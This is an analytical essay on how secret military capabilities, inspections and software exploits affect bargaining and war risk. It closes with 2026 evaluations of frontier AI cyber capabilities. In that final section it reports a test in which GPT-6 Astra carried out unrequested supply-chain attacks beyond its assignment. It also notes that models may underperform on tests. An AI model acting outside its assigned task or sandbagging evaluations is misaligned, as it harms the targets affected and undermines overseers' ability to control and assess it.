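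Making weapons more expensive can make war more likely. If arming costs A 0.10 instead of 0.05, war happens one time in five. A would no longer arm if B usually made the generous offer, so B must make the low offer more often for A's choice to remain uncertain. A gives up arming only when it costs more than 0.3, the difference between the two offers. In later work with two colleagues, Meirowitz and Morelli found similarly that higher arming costs make destructive wars more likely in their own model. Sanctions that make weapons harder to build without preventing a state from building them could therefore be worse than none, although the sanctions on Iraq seem to have been severe enough to make it stop.

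Baliga and Sjöström point out that a leader who arms whenever the cost is low enough, and who alone knows that cost, creates the same uncertainty as one who chooses at random. For this argument to apply to Iraq, it is enough that the Americans could not tell whether Saddam would find arming worthwhile.

More private information does not always mean more war. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that is unsure of its own strength and can pay to learn it in secret, for instance through exercises or weapons tests. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 or 0.2, each equally likely, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If neither side can find out which, B offers 0.3 and A accepts. If A can find out for free, B's best offer is 0.1, which a strong A rejects, so they fight half the time.

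If learning its own strength lowers A's payoff by 0.02, A learns it only two times in three. B still offers 0.1 four times in five, and an A that has not learned its strength rejects that offer because war is worth 0.3 to it on average. They then fight six times in ten, more often than when learning did not lower A's payoff. Gibilisco and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model, where the risk of war is highest when learning lowers the payoff by a moderate amount. A state that learns it is weak may accept poor terms it would otherwise refuse. In the models of secret arming, by contrast, secrecy only increases the risk of war.

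### When doubt can replace a weapon

Secrecy reduced arming in the first example, and Baliga and Sjöström use this effect to argue for tolerating ambiguity. In their model, a small power may try to develop advanced weapons and may refuse inspections, and a big power then decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack; a hawk, who attacks regardless; or an opportunist, who attacks an unarmed country but attacks an armed one only if he thinks its leader is especially dangerous.

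If inspections reveal everything, an unarmed small power has no protection from opportunists, so it always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed, so it has less need to build a weapon.

An armed country might still want to show its weapons, which would start the unravelling described earlier. Baliga and Sjöström prevent this in their model by assuming that inspectors can count weapons but can't tell what a leader intends to do with them. A few small-power leaders are of a type they call "crazy", who might share weapons with terrorists and who gain most from having them. If a country unexpectedly reveals its weapons, the big power concludes that its leader is of this type and is more likely to attack.

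The next table applies their formulas to illustrative numbers. In this example, half of all attempts to develop weapons succeed, and one in ten small-power leaders is dangerous. Among big-power leaders, 50 per cent are doves, 22 per cent are opportunists and 28 per cent are hawks.

| | Inspections reveal everything | The small power refuses inspections |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary leader tries to arm | 100% | 56% |
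| The small power ends up armed | 50% | 30% |
| Risk of attack if armed | 28% | 45% |
| Risk of attack if unarmed | 50% | 45% |
| Overall risk of attack | 39% | 45% |

(For anyone who wants to check the table, the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The other losses are 1 more for attacking an armed country, 0.4 for leaving an ordinary leader armed, and 2 for leaving a dangerous one armed. An attack costs the small power 1 if it is unarmed and 0.02 if it is armed, and trying to arm costs it about 0.22.)

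Ambiguity makes an attack somewhat more likely here, but every type of big-power leader still prefers it, because the small power is much less likely to have weapons. An ordinary small-power leader prefers it too, since it often saves him the cost of arming. This result depends on how much weapons cost. If they are cheap, he will probably build them with or without inspections, and opportunists would rather know whether he has them. If they are expensive enough, he won't build them even if inspectors reveal that he has none, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

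Baliga and Sjöström also consider a case where the big power speaks first. In one equilibrium, some opportunists make tough demands for inspections, because opportunists are the only type that would act on the results. Doves and hawks are conciliatory, since each already knows what it will do and wants to face as few weapons as possible. A conciliatory message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

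The big power could do even better if it could promise not to attack a country that inspectors found to be unarmed. It can't make that promise credibly, for the same reason that Iraq could not have credibly promised the coalition good terms in exchange for the coalition's war plan. Without inspections, an opportunistic power that might attack an unarmed country can't tell whether it is safe to do so.

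Ambiguity about its weapons could help Iraq deter an opportunist. But Baliga and Sjöström also mention a "tough dove", who would leave an unarmed country alone and attack one that might have weapons. The American government justified the invasion in those terms. If it meant what it said, Saddam's ambiguity made an attack more likely.

### Attacking without proof

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how a rational state might attack a country that is not arming. In their model, state A's new weapons take time to become useful, so its rival B can attack before they do. If B could see A's decision to arm, it would threaten a preventive war and A would not arm. If A can arm unseen, it may hope to finish its weapons before B finds out. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that A is arming.

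Suppose new weapons would cost A 0.05 and be worth 0.4 to A in future bargaining, and a war now would cost the two sides a combined 0.2. With these illustrative numbers, the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give the following results.

| Chance that B detects arming | How often A arms | How often B attacks after seeing nothing | Overall risk of war | Share of wars in which A was not arming |
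|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 83% | 30% |
| 80% | 83% | 38% | 79% | 8% |
| 90% | Never | Never | None | None |

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars rarer, but in the example it barely reduces the overall risk of war until the chance of detection reaches 87.5 per cent. Below that level, A arms more often as detection improves. When B's intelligence is good, finding nothing reassures it, so B would consider attacking without evidence only if A were quite likely to arm. Above that level, A expects so little from secret arming that it doesn't try, and B has no reason to attack.

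If a preventive war would keep A from arming for many years, B will start one on a weaker suspicion, so more of these wars will be fought against countries that were not arming. This fits Iraq, where the Americans planned to replace the regime. If the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed 0.4, B would not attack and A would arm. The Americans expected much smaller losses than they suffered, so a better forecast of the occupation might have prevented the invasion even without better intelligence on the weapons.

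In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) offered this theory as a new explanation for the war. It accounts for an invasion without proof, but it assumes that B judges the chance of arming correctly. In the example with 50 per cent detection, B attacks knowing that A may be innocent. American leaders told the public they were certain, and their agencies had treated a lack of evidence as roughly what a skilled deceiver would leave behind. If the leaders really were that confident, then unlike B, they did not knowingly gamble on an uncertain threat.

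### Enough to reassure, too much to be safe

A country that isn't arming could escape this danger by letting its rival inspect it. Debs and Monteiro argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no weapons, but Coe and Vaynman think that inspectors with permanent access to every possible site could have satisfied the United States. They think Iraq refused such access because it would have revealed too much other information.

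In their model, state A can try to arm in secret, and state B can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The two states can instead make a deal in which A stays unarmed and B gives it better terms. The deal must meet one requirement for each side.

The transparency requirement protects B. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, A will keep its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

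λ is the chance that A's attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what A gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most B can offer A to keep the deal. The left side is the reward A can expect to lose by cheating, since B finds out by detecting the attempt or by seeing the finished weapons.

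For example, if λ is 0.2, G is 1, k is 0.02 and S is 0.3, B must detect at least half of all attempts. If A needs longer to develop the weapons, so that λ is 0.1, B needs to detect only about one in five. Iraq had kept its scientists and could have rebuilt its programmes fairly quickly, so it needed close watching.

The security requirement protects A, because inspectors may learn things that would help B in a war. The deal fails if B would rather use that knowledge than keep its promises. Coe and Vaynman add what B could get by attacking A after it has opened to inspectors to what A could get by expelling them and arming. For the deal to hold, the total must not exceed the value of everything the two sides have to divide.

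In a single round, if A's alternative is to fight with its secrets intact, this reduces to the limit on showing a rival any other military secret, which is that the exposure loss cannot exceed the joint costs of war. Suppose that limit is 0.2 and B must detect half of all attempts to arm.

| Access | Chance of detecting arming | Exposure loss | Why the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 0.20 | 0 | B is not assured |
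| Declared factories | 0.35 | 0.05 | B is not assured |
| All sites except palaces and security offices | 0.45 | 0.10 | B is not assured |
| Everywhere | 0.90 | 0.35 | A is not safe |

No level of access in this table supports a deal. If the palaces held no other secrets and full access brought an exposure loss of only 0.10, the last row would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman prove that when monitoring has no effect on how a war would go, some level of access is always enough for a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the risk that inspectors will see other secrets, and it is worst where a state keeps those secrets in the same places as the weapons.

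### Palaces and bodyguards

The sites that inspectors in Iraq most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a search would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to visit its sites and interview its staff, but it was also in charge of his personal security.

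Saddam had good reason to fear what the United States would do with this information, since it was running a covert campaign to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA placed its own people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings that American forces captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman, who rely largely on Koblentz's research here, report that almost all the obstructed visits were to such sites.

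The pattern is persuasive evidence that fear of exposure contributed to the obstruction, though a state hiding weapons might also have put them in its best-guarded buildings. The recordings help separate the two explanations because they show the regime worrying about its own safety when it had no hidden weapons to protect.

American officials mostly missed this. They reasoned that a country with nothing to hide would let inspectors in, so Iraq's refusals showed guilt. Buyers reason the same way when they assume the worst of a seller's silence, and they are right if the seller can disclose at no cost. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be refusing in order to protect the regime, but high-level officials still read the refusals as evidence of weapons.

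This mistake does not fit the model well, because the model assumes that both sides know how much an inspection would expose. If the American government had understood Saddam's fears, it still might not have been able to make a safe deal, but it would have had less reason to treat his refusals as proof. A misunderstanding may therefore explain part of what Coe and Vaynman attribute to the trade-off.

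They conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and that the war would have been avoided. This seems too strong. Saddam hoped to restart the programmes after the sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have stopped him. He also needed to believe that complying would end the sanctions. Pauly (2025), in *The art of coercion*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target expects to escape punishment by giving way. Saddam had little reason to expect this after October 1998, when Congress passed a law that supported removing him. If the United States was going to punish Iraq whatever the inspectors found, Iraq had nothing to gain from opening up, even at sites that held no other secrets.

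Iraq's last months before the invasion are also hard to explain by the trade-off alone. In December 2002 Iraq let inspectors into a presidential palace, and the United States invaded anyway. A defender of the theory could answer that a few months of access under threat of war could not show what Iraq would do once the troops went home. The deal Coe and Vaynman have in mind required permanent inspections. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest expense despite an insurgency, as proof that thorough inspection was possible. But the group worked after the regime had fallen, when Saddam's guards could no longer keep it out.

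### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on two other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal cheating without inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to watch because conscription let an army expand fast and factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft.

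Inspectors could have checked these forces, as they had in Germany after the First World War. France wanted such inspections, but Britain resisted because they would have shown how little war material it had, which a British minister in 1933 called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help protect France from a German attack, and evidence of its weakness would have made that promise less credible. Like Iraq, Britain wanted to hide its weakness from possible enemies, but it also had to hide it from France.

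During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear weapons in 1964 but later limited some of them in the SALT I agreement. By then, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers could escape the satellites. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of these missiles. The Soviets refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections that both governments considered safe.

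This pair of cases is stronger evidence than Iraq, because the same two rivals failed to agree and then succeeded after the means of checking changed. Other things changed too, including the Soviet leadership. Mikhail Gorbachev's government came to think that its military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. That supports the theory's emphasis on how much leaders think they would lose from exposure, but the new leaders also wanted a deal more than the old ones had.

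Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since governments may also have failed to agree because they disliked the proposed limits or their own arms industries objected.

One way around the trade-off is to let a third party inspect everything and report only whether the state is keeping its promise. UNSCOM was supposed to work roughly this way, but its teams included CIA officers, so Iraq could not assume that what the inspectors saw would stay with the UN.

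## Software exploits: weapons that a patch can disable

Full inspections would have shown Iraq's enemies how Saddam's guards worked, but Iraq would still have had its army. A state whose advantage is a software exploit can lose that whole advantage by revealing the exploit. Most programs contain flaws, and an exploit is a working method of using one, for instance to read a rival's messages or shut down its radar. If the rival learns which flaw the exploit uses, it can fix the program.

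The price of an exploit depends heavily on secrecy. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about, sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market but are worth almost nothing after public disclosure. Stuxnet, the code that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched their systems against it within weeks of discovering it.

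In the opening example, A would win with probability 0.8 if its secret held, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Suppose one exploit accounts for the whole gap between 0.8 and 0.4. If A shows it to B and B repairs the flaw, A's chance falls to 0.4. B's old estimate is now correct, so B has no reason to improve its offer.

A disclosure of this kind can never help A. The exposure loss and the disagreement about the odds both equal the amount the exploit adds to A's chance of winning. If that amount is less than the joint war costs of 0.2, the two sides can settle without a disclosure, and A gets better odds by keeping quiet. If it is more, they need a disclosure to settle, but B will then offer less than A could have expected from fighting.

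A vague claim would look like a bluff, as with other clandestine weapons, and Gartzke and Lindsay argue that any threat detailed enough to convince the target is also detailed enough for it to defeat. (Some cryptographic methods aim to prove that an exploit exists without identifying the flaw.)

The main exception is a flaw that B can't repair in time. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom reveal their attack, but the company still pays if the ransom is less than the cost of recovery. In the example, A does better by disclosing if B's chance of repairing the flaw before a war is below one in four, because the exposure loss is then below 0.1.

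### One exploit and the ability to find more

A state that can find one exploit can often find others, and patching the first does not remove that ability. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of A's exploits independently has an even chance of working when A needs it, and that A wins with probability 0.8 if at least one works and 0.4 if none do.

| Exploits A holds | A's chance of winning | After A gives one up | Exposure loss |
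|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

If A has five exploits, it loses very little by showing B one of them. If B knows that A has either no exploits or a programme that has produced five, a single demonstration proves that A has the programme. Both sides then put A's chance of winning at about 0.78. If they settle in the middle, A gets 0.78, compared with the 0.69 it could expect from keeping its exploits secret and fighting.

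B may wonder, though, whether A was lucky to find one exploit and has no more. If B thinks it equally likely that A started with one exploit or five, the demonstration raises its estimate of A's chance of winning only to 0.59. B will then offer at most 0.69, so A gains nothing from the demonstration. A can remove the doubt by showing a second exploit, which it couldn't do if it had started with only one. If it started with five, it would have three left and a 0.75 chance of winning, so it could still settle on better terms than it would get by fighting.

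This works less well if the exploits resemble each other. B might study the one it has seen and find the flaws behind the rest, or it might disconnect the system they were meant to reach. A can reduce that risk by demonstrating an exploit against software that has little to do with its real target, but B may then doubt that A can reach the target at all.

States seldom make such demonstrations on purpose. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably deterred some attacks through the reputation it gained from Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about its electronic spying. American officials had not intended either disclosure, and many condemned the leaks for exposing spying methods.

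### Public cyber forces and secret ones

A government can also advertise its capacity without revealing any exploits. Nadiya Kostyuk, a political scientist, has studied "public cyberinstitutions", her term for visible efforts to signal how well a country can attack and defend in cyberspace. The Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Cyber Securitization* gives the example of a state that sets up a cyber unit and discloses its estimated budget and staff. Other states may then take its threats more seriously, without learning which flaws the unit knows.

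Kostyuk (2021), in *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, built a model in which an adversary does not know how capable a middle power is, though the middle power itself does. She found that public institutions can deter some seriously damaging attacks, but only by adversaries susceptible to the burdens these institutions create. The institutions also lead states to spend too much on visible efforts, weak states to look strong and strong states to avoid being mistaken for weak ones that are pretending. Both end up with less cyber capacity overall. Kostyuk uses election interference campaigns to show that her results are plausible, which is a weaker test than comparing many states with and without such institutions.

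A therefore avoids the exposure loss by keeping its exploits secret, but it has fewer of them because it has spent money on a unit that B can see.

A reputation for having exploits can help A and B agree on odds even if B never learns any details. In the earlier example, A has one reliable exploit and wants odds of at least 0.7. If B thinks there is an even chance that A has such an exploit, B's estimate of A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and B could accept 0.7. But if B can make only one final offer, the risk-return trade-off still favours a low offer unless B thinks the chance that A has the exploit is at least two in three.

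### Secret attacks on nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay are most worried about cyber operations against the systems that governments use to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. (Jon Lindsay is a different scholar from David Lindsey, whose model explained secret war plans.) They point out that disclosing nuclear weapons, unlike most weapons, does little harm to their owner. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, because an enemy that knew about the missiles still couldn't stop them all. This openness helped the two superpowers agree on what a war would do to them.

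A secret cyber operation can undo that agreement. Suppose two nuclear powers initially believe that a war would do each of them damage worth five times what they are quarrelling over. B expects A to accept almost any settlement, so B stands firm. But A has secretly disabled B's ability to launch its missiles. A now expects to win a war with probability 0.9 and to suffer damage worth only 0.1 of what is in dispute, so it would rather fight than accept odds below 0.8. B would offer 0.8 if it knew about the operation, but A can't tell B, because B would then repair the system.

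Odds that suit both sides exist all along, unlike in the earlier examples. B thinks A will back down, so it doesn't offer those odds. B may even raise the stakes, and so might an ally that relies on B's missiles for protection.

Many analysts had worried about the opposite case, in which the target notices the attack and launches its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen but think an attack the target doesn't notice is more dangerous, because a target that learns how weak it is may decide to compromise. They set out the possible results of a crisis as follows.

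| What B knows | A has not compromised B's system | A has compromised B's system |
|---|---|---|
| B detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| B detects a problem it can't fix | A can bluff, or B may strike first | A can coerce B, or B may strike first |
| B detects a problem and fixes it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

Even when A can reveal its advantage and use it to coerce B, the advantage is usually brief, and B can go back on its concessions after repairing the system.

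By this reasoning, the most dangerous pairs are a state that is very good at cyber operations and a weaker one with a small arsenal, such as the United States and North Korea. Green and Long mention alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic means to stop North Korean missiles before launch. If the North Koreans don't know which weaknesses these efforts exploit, they may overestimate their own deterrent in a crisis.

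Gartzke and Lindsay's historical example is CANOPY WING, a secret American programme against Soviet command and control. According to documents that East German intelligence obtained, it included plans to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack and to send false orders in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme would have been useful only together with a strike on Soviet nuclear forces, because a temporary disruption would have achieved little by itself and the Soviets would have fixed the vulnerability afterwards. The United States therefore had one chance to use the programme and a strong reason to use it in a massive attack.

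The example is good evidence that a government would prepare such an operation, but it can't show that the secret made a crisis worse, because Gartzke and Lindsay cite no crisis in which the secret mattered. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme through espionage recalled that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". That sounds more like the caution Gartzke and Lindsay expect from an informed target than a rush to attack.

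### How sure the attacker can be

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay 2019) gives reasons to doubt that many states could manage this. An attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of the target system, rehearsals, and some idea of how its operators would react when it failed. Engineers can test a warhead design on a range, but attackers have to build almost every cyber operation for a single target. The target's systems also change once a war begins, as they suffer damage and commanders switch to reserve equipment. An attacker would want other weapons ready in case the operation failed, so Lindsay expects such attempts mainly from states that have nuclear weapons themselves.

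He lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and stresses that all of them are very unlikely. He still thinks the most dangerous is secretly disabling an enemy's nuclear command. Most of the others require someone to panic, misread a signal or make a technical mistake, but this one could lead to escalation even if leaders are thinking clearly.

Unreliable access makes war less likely if the attacker takes the unreliability into account. Suppose the exploit in the non-nuclear example has a 50% chance of working. A's true chance of winning is then 0.6 instead of 0.8, and A would accept odds of 0.5, which B is willing to offer. But if A wrongly believes that the exploit is certain to work, it holds out for 0.7 and the two sides fight.

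An experiment suggests that people tend to overrate their exploits. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear state facing an equally strong rival, which took over a border region in the first scenario and invaded in the second. Some teams received an exploit that could stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the rival had such an exploit against them, some were in both situations, and the rest were in neither.

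In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with 21 per cent of those with only the exploit and 11 per cent of those with both.

With 115 teams in four groups, 21 per cent is only about six teams. The instructions also told players that the exploit had "a high probability of success", so some of their confidence came from the game. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, since nobody had told them it would work.

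Gartzke and Lindsay expected the danger to come largely from an overconfident target, but in the game it seemed to come at least as much from an overconfident attacker. The game did not test their central case directly, because the vulnerable teams knew about their weakness and no team faced a live opponent with which it could bargain. Still, many players on the vulnerable teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, which fits the idea that an informed target is more cautious.

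Some vulnerable teams also looked for ways to work around the flaw. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate if the rival attacked the command system, and to tell the rival so. This would make the exploit less useful even if the team never found the flaw. But delegating that authority makes an accidental launch more likely, so disclosing an exploit can leave both sides worse off than if the team had patched the flaw.

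### How long flaws stay secret

An exploit can also stop working without its owner disclosing it, because someone else may find the flaw. The first public study of flaws that were still secret at the time was *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It used data on more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. Federal Times reported that 40 per cent of them were still unknown to the public, and that the median time to build a working exploit after finding a flaw was 22 days.

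On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. The chance that somebody else would find the same flaw was about 5.7 per cent a year, according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). The Intercept (2017) reported that a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or longer and a quarter less than 18 months. Lifetimes would vary about this much if every exploit, whatever its age, had roughly a one-in-seven chance of failing each year. Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones, so an owner could not easily tell which of its exploits would last.

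These figures support hoarding exploits, because at that rate one a government finds today has about a 65 per cent chance of still working in three years. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warned that the dataset was small and possibly unusual. It also pointed out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas a government needs to know how often a rival agency finds them in secret. If B has secretly found and repaired a flaw, A will keep demanding odds based on an exploit that no longer works, as it would after an unnoticed theft.

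### What faster discovery changes

RAND's data end in 2016, before AI could do much of the work of finding flaws, so they are a poor guide to how long an exploit lasts in 2026. If AI lets defenders find and patch flaws much faster, the average exploit will last less time, and saving one will be worth less.

Suppose A can use an exploit now for intelligence or keep it for a crisis three years away, when it would be worth three times as much. If exploits last 6.9 years on average, waiting is clearly better. If they last less than about 2.7 years on average, A should use the exploit now. With an average life of six months, only about one exploit in 400 would last until the crisis.

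Slow disputes could be easier to settle if exploits had shorter lives. In the example with one reliable exploit, if a war could not begin for a year, an exploit with an average life of 6.9 years would add about 0.35 to A's chance of winning, which is still too much for a settlement. An average life of six months would reduce that to about 0.05, making the two sides' estimates close enough for a settlement.

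The situation is different if A can attack at once. The exploit is still worth 0.4, but A knows it will probably be worthless next year, so A has a reason to start the dispute now, or to fight rather than accept a delay. Faster patching could reduce the number of secret exploits but make the remaining ones more dangerous.

The attacker can use AI too. The number of working exploits a state holds is roughly the number it finds per year multiplied by their average life in years. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

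| Who uses AI | A finds per year | Average life | Working exploits | Time to replace one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 5 years | 5 | 1 year |
| Only B, to find and patch flaws | 1 | 6 months | 0 or 1 | 1 year |
| Only A, to find exploits | 10 | 5 years | 50 | 5 weeks |
| Both | 10 | 6 months | 5 | 5 weeks |

If both sides use AI, A may have the same number of exploits as before, but it can replace one in about five weeks. A then loses even less by showing B an exploit than in the earlier example, and it can repeat the demonstration whenever B doubts it. If AI helps only B's defenders, A usually has at most one exploit, and showing it would again let B patch it and leave A with none.

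The benefit to defenders also depends on how fast they can install patches. Finding a flaw doesn't help B much if the repair takes years, and some of the most important systems are old. In 2015 the head of the American nuclear forces told Congress that the risks to nuclear command were growing as its equipment aged. An exploit against such a system might keep working much longer than one against a web browser.

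If exploits became short-lived and easy to replace, A's main secret would be how quickly it could find new ones. B can't patch that ability, but it can roughly estimate what A would find by searching its own software with a similar AI system. The estimate will be good only if the two systems are about equally capable, and A may be keeping a better one secret.

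## Frontier AI models in 2026: what developers disclose and what rivals can infer

If one side has a better AI system than its rival, the rival has to judge that system from outside. In 2026 it had a lot of published material to draw on. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each announced a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous to offer to everyone, and each published evidence of what its model could do. Suppose A is the United States, B is a rival power, and both want something they cannot share. B would like to know how much these models add to A's chance of winning. The companies were writing for customers, regulators and the people who defend software, not to answer that question, and they had an interest in seeming both impressive and careful.

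### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and reported that, over a few weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. AI News' *Anthropic keeps new AI model private* describes one of them, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. The model found the flaw and built a working exploit with no human help after the initial request to look for a bug.

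The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

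Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing, a group of companies that use it to find and repair flaws in important software, and promised $100 million in credits to pay for the work. Newton Cheng, who leads Anthropic's cyber testing, said the model's cybersecurity capabilities were the reason the company did not plan a general release. Anthropic published technical details of only some of the flaws. It also published a 244-page description of the model, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before done this for a model it was not selling. The Pentagon made a similar choice when it revealed what stealth aircraft could do but not how they did it.

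*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to restrict who gets a model instead of trying to make its answers harmless. The paper considers an AI that advises a defender and an attacker in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the AI can't tell them apart, both can get the same advice. Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, knowing the defender's best strategy makes the best attack easier to work out. So in a broad class of these games, advice that always lets the defender find the best strategy also always lets a capable attacker find the best attack. Vetting users avoids the problem, and the paper cites Project Glasswing as an example.

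The repairs can also weaken A, because B's government and companies use many of the same operating systems and browsers, and each patch removes a flaw that an American agency might have exploited. That matters little if A can quickly find more flaws, as we saw with exploits in general. B's software becomes safer, and B has a reason to raise its estimate of A's strength.

It is less clear how far B should raise it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* collects the public evidence because sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that releasing it caused no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what a government could do with such a model.

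### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its most dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above "High" in OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI began offering Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

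B can therefore buy access to Astra and measure most of its abilities, which gives better evidence than an announcement. But B can't test the functions that would matter most in a cyber war. For those it has only the label "Critical", which indicates that Astra has reached a threshold but not how far above it Astra is. The label can also reflect caution. OpenAI had treated an earlier model as High as a precaution, and in August, before it labelled Astra Critical, it said only that it could not rule out that level.

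AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence of skill gives B reason to raise its estimate of A's strength. It also suggests that A may not fully control the system, which A should consider before relying on it to go to war.

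### Scores that depend on the test

On the day it launched, Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view.

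The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is a better guide to what Astra can do for an owner who builds good software around it, as a military surely would. A rival that looks only at the lower score could seriously underestimate A.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had similar trouble with its "time horizon" measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and did not consider them robust. It had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A test that is too easy for the best models can't show how much better one is than another.

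Small samples add to the uncertainty. The two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested took over the first network in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain the difference, because a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time would score 3 or lower in more than a quarter of such tests and 6 or higher in another quarter. The newer version's success on the second, previously unsolved network is better evidence that it had improved. Neither result shows how the model would perform in a war, because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. A model may also perform below its ability on a test.

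A developer with full access to its own model may therefore not know its p_s. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if its model takes over B's military network and 0.4 if it doesn't, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. From the published results, A expects the model to succeed 60 per cent of the time. B thinks its defenders would cut that to 10 per cent.

| Independent attempts A can make | A's estimate of winning | B's estimate of A winning | Odds that suit both |
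|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.54 only |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.51 | None |

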